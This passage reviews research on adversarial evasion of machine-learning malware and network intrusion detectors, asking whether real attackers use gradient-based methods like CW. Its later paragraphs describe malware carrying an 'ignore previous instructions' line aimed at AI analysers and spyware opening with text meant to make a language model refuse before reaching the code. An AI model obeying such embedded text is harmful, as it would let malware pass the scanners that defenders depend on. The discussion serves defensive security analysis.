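The CW attack needs gradients, so its practical importance depends partly on whether real attackers compute them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), including researchers from Meta and the antivirus company Norton, argue that attackers rarely need to. They say there is abundant evidence from practice that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. Their supporting material includes screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages and data from a 2021 competition in fooling phishing detectors.

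Later work on network intrusion detection largely accepts the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese's statement that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to hide a real intrusion. It adds that outsiders cannot see a detector's parameters or easily query it, and that the features depend on each other too closely for an attacker to change them freely. These points support its argument that the drawbacks of special defences against gradient-based attacks outweigh their benefits.

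*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) agrees with the general conclusion but points out that Apruzzese and colleagues did not focus on network intrusion and could not identify an attacker who computed gradients. Such an attacker would be hard to identify, because a company that finds a disguised file can examine what changed but may not be able to tell whether the file's author used gradients, random trials or guesswork.

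A detector can still be vulnerable to attackers who avoid gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* itself describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries, as the most practical kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked the network that Gmail uses to identify file types, expect that an attacker could replace their gradient calculation with random changes and keep the best candidate at each step. This would need more trials, because gradients show which bytes are worth changing.

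In two recent cases, malware authors used text to try to mislead AI systems. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a malware sample that contained an instruction for any AI model reading it to ignore its previous instructions. The company's summary, *AI Evasion*, presents the sample as apparently the first documented malware written to manipulate an AI-based detector directly. The attempt failed against the models the researchers tried, and the sample looked like an unfinished experiment.

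A year later, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reported on spyware that opens with text meant to disrupt a language model. A poorly designed scanner that passes the start of a file to such a model might get a refusal or a verdict before the model reaches the malicious code. Ordinary pattern matching and checks on the program's behaviour still work.

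Neither case gives an error rate for a detector in use, so they cannot show how often such tricks succeed. They show that some attackers now write malware with AI-based detection in mind, using methods much simpler than CW. An FNR measured under CW is therefore more useful as a warning of what a well-informed attacker could do than as an estimate of how many attacks a detector currently misses.
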